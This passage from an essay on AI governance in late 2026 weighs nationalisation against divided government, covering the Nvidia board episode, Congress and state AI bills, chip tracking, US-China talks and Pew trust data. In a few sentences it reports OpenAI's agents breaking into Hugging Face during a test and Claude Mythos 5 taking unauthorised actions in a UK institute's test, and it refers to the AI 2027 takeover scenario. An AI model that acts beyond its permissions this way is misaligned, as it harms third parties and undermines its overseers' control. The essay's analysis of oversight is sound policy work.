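The episode weakens one argument for nationalisation, because officials who can stop a product with a letter don't need to own the company to prevent a dangerous release. But the letter didn't stop Anthropic from training models, and Hausenloy and colleagues think the danger could begin during training.

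### The president and Nvidia's board

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026, after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a businesswoman he had a close relationship with to be a Chinese intelligence asset. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think national security or company secrets had been compromised. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring Huang back. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, who had reinstated him by 23 November.

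OpenAI's directors gave way to employees in 2023, and Nvidia's directors gave way to a president. Bostrom assumes that the company and the government can each veto a reckless decision, but the two vetoes are less independent if the president can influence who runs the company. A chief executive who owed his job to the president would find it hard to refuse him. Nvidia doesn't build the most advanced models, but the same pressure might work on an AI company that does.

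The episode also fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's security argument, in which he expects the government to take espionage more seriously than companies do. The board at first refused to take back an executive at the centre of a spying investigation, and the president persuaded it to change its mind. No published evidence shows that Huang leaked anything, and Trump may have been right about him, but Trump acted before the public had seen the results of the board's inquiry.

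### What Congress and the states can do

In September 2026 Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Aschenbrenner's Burkean argument is nearly the opposite, because it relies on institutions that work whatever the president is like. He wrote that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years".

The November elections are some evidence for his view. The president's party lost both houses of Congress, and Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their committees can issue subpoenas from January, and incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and government surveillance.

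Seeing what the executive does will be easier than stopping it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Removing a president also takes 67 senators. Either house can on its own refuse to fund something, but private investors are paying for the most advanced AI.

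As of October, Congress hadn't passed any law broadly regulating AI, according to KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also override state AI laws.

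A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test and the model involved was unreleased, so the bill as written might not cover the accident that prompted it. It could also miss the most dangerous stage of the *AI 2027* scenario, when OpenBrain uses its best AI only inside the company.

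Changes to another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would help with this. Lau and colleagues report that the bill's Democratic author is adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new AI. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to them.

States have moved faster, and the White House has tried to restrain them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Congress had been less willing to restrain the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

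Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill failed in the senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in his party's primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the proposal back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

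This is roughly how divided government is supposed to work. The president can obstruct a state but can't choose its legislators. However, states generally can't regulate the federal government as they can companies, so moving the most advanced AI into a national project would put it largely outside their authority. Aschenbrenner doesn't count this among the drawbacks.

Courts mostly act after an order has taken effect. A company can sue over an order like the one in June, but it has to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. That delay is tolerable when the order affects sales for a few weeks, but it would be much less tolerable in the last months of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

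### What officials have managed to find out

Governments have been better at testing AI than Aschenbrenner's history of slow officials might suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, independently of Anthropic's search. This is good evidence of technical skill in a state body. It is little guide to what happens when a state body is in charge, because the institute can't order an American company to act on such a finding.

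American security agencies also seem able to work with companies on urgent technical problems. According to thezvi, three of them issued a joint statement in early December on recent advances in codebreaking and cyberattacks. They and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

The record on chips is worse, and Plan A depends on governments knowing where chips are. As of May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, though none had been shipped. Alibaba and Tencent are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres in other countries until the department issued a rule against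 this on 16 November.

Lau and colleagues also describe Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents had spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce put trade restrictions on Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about a year later and after newspapers had covered the story. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The AI Futures Project's hope of locating 98.5 per cent of existing chips looks optimistic if such a large Nvidia customer can stay under suspicion for that long, although Plan A would have China helping with the search.

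The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Unlike METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic invited in, the Commission doesn't need a company's invitation. But its strongest threat is exclusion from the European market, which matters most to a company that still needs European customers.

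### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the warning channel later that month. By mid-November it still wasn't working, and the two countries relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

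The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account in Global Times, reports a much vaguer call from Xi for AI to remain under human control.

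On 29 September, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. But less than two months later, he announced "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations. The table compares what Plan A would need with what the two governments had made public by late November.

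| What a verified slowdown needs | What the two governments had announced |
|---|---|
| A shared limit on how capable AI may become | No limit; Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" |
| A joint count of existing chips and control of new ones | No joint count; new American restrictions, which China opposes |
| Inspectors in each other's data centres | None |
| Early warning of accidents | A channel, agreed but not yet working in mid-November |
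| Common methods for testing AI | Plans to exchange good practice |
| A response if one side cheats | None |

An alert channel is also limited to what a government knows and is willing to share. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the break-in, so nobody could have used a hotline to warn Beijing during the attack. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be even harder to check, because neither side can easily inspect the software in the other's weapons.

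These limited talks could still be a first step, since governments that have never exchanged a warning about AI are unlikely to start with inspections. But Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a leader who values winning that highly would need thorough inspections before he held back. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

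The United States has also been organising its partners. In November it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the ten signatories are among the nine founders MacAskill wants for his consortium. The Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign. The signatories promise to work together against theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure. The declaration looks more like Aschenbrenner's alliance than Intelsat, because America's partners help protect a mostly American industry but get no votes on what it builds.

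### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across these countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own government to do this and 47 per cent did not.

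These answers show how far respondents trust a leader, but whether it deserves that trust depends on what it can and will do, and on who can stop it. Few respondents can have known which powers the Commission would hold or how well American officials track chips, so many were probably giving their general opinion of the EU, the United States or China. Pew's wording also combines competence and accountability in the word "effectively". And Pew asked about regulating AI that other people build, so someone who trusts the EU to fine a company might still not want it to run a superintelligence.

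Public trust has practical effects. A consortium that most people distrusted would struggle to keep its members, and voters who distrust a government are more likely to demand that someone inspect its work. The committee in *AI 2027* gives up checking its AI because nothing has gone wrong, and a public that trusted its government's project could make the same mistake.
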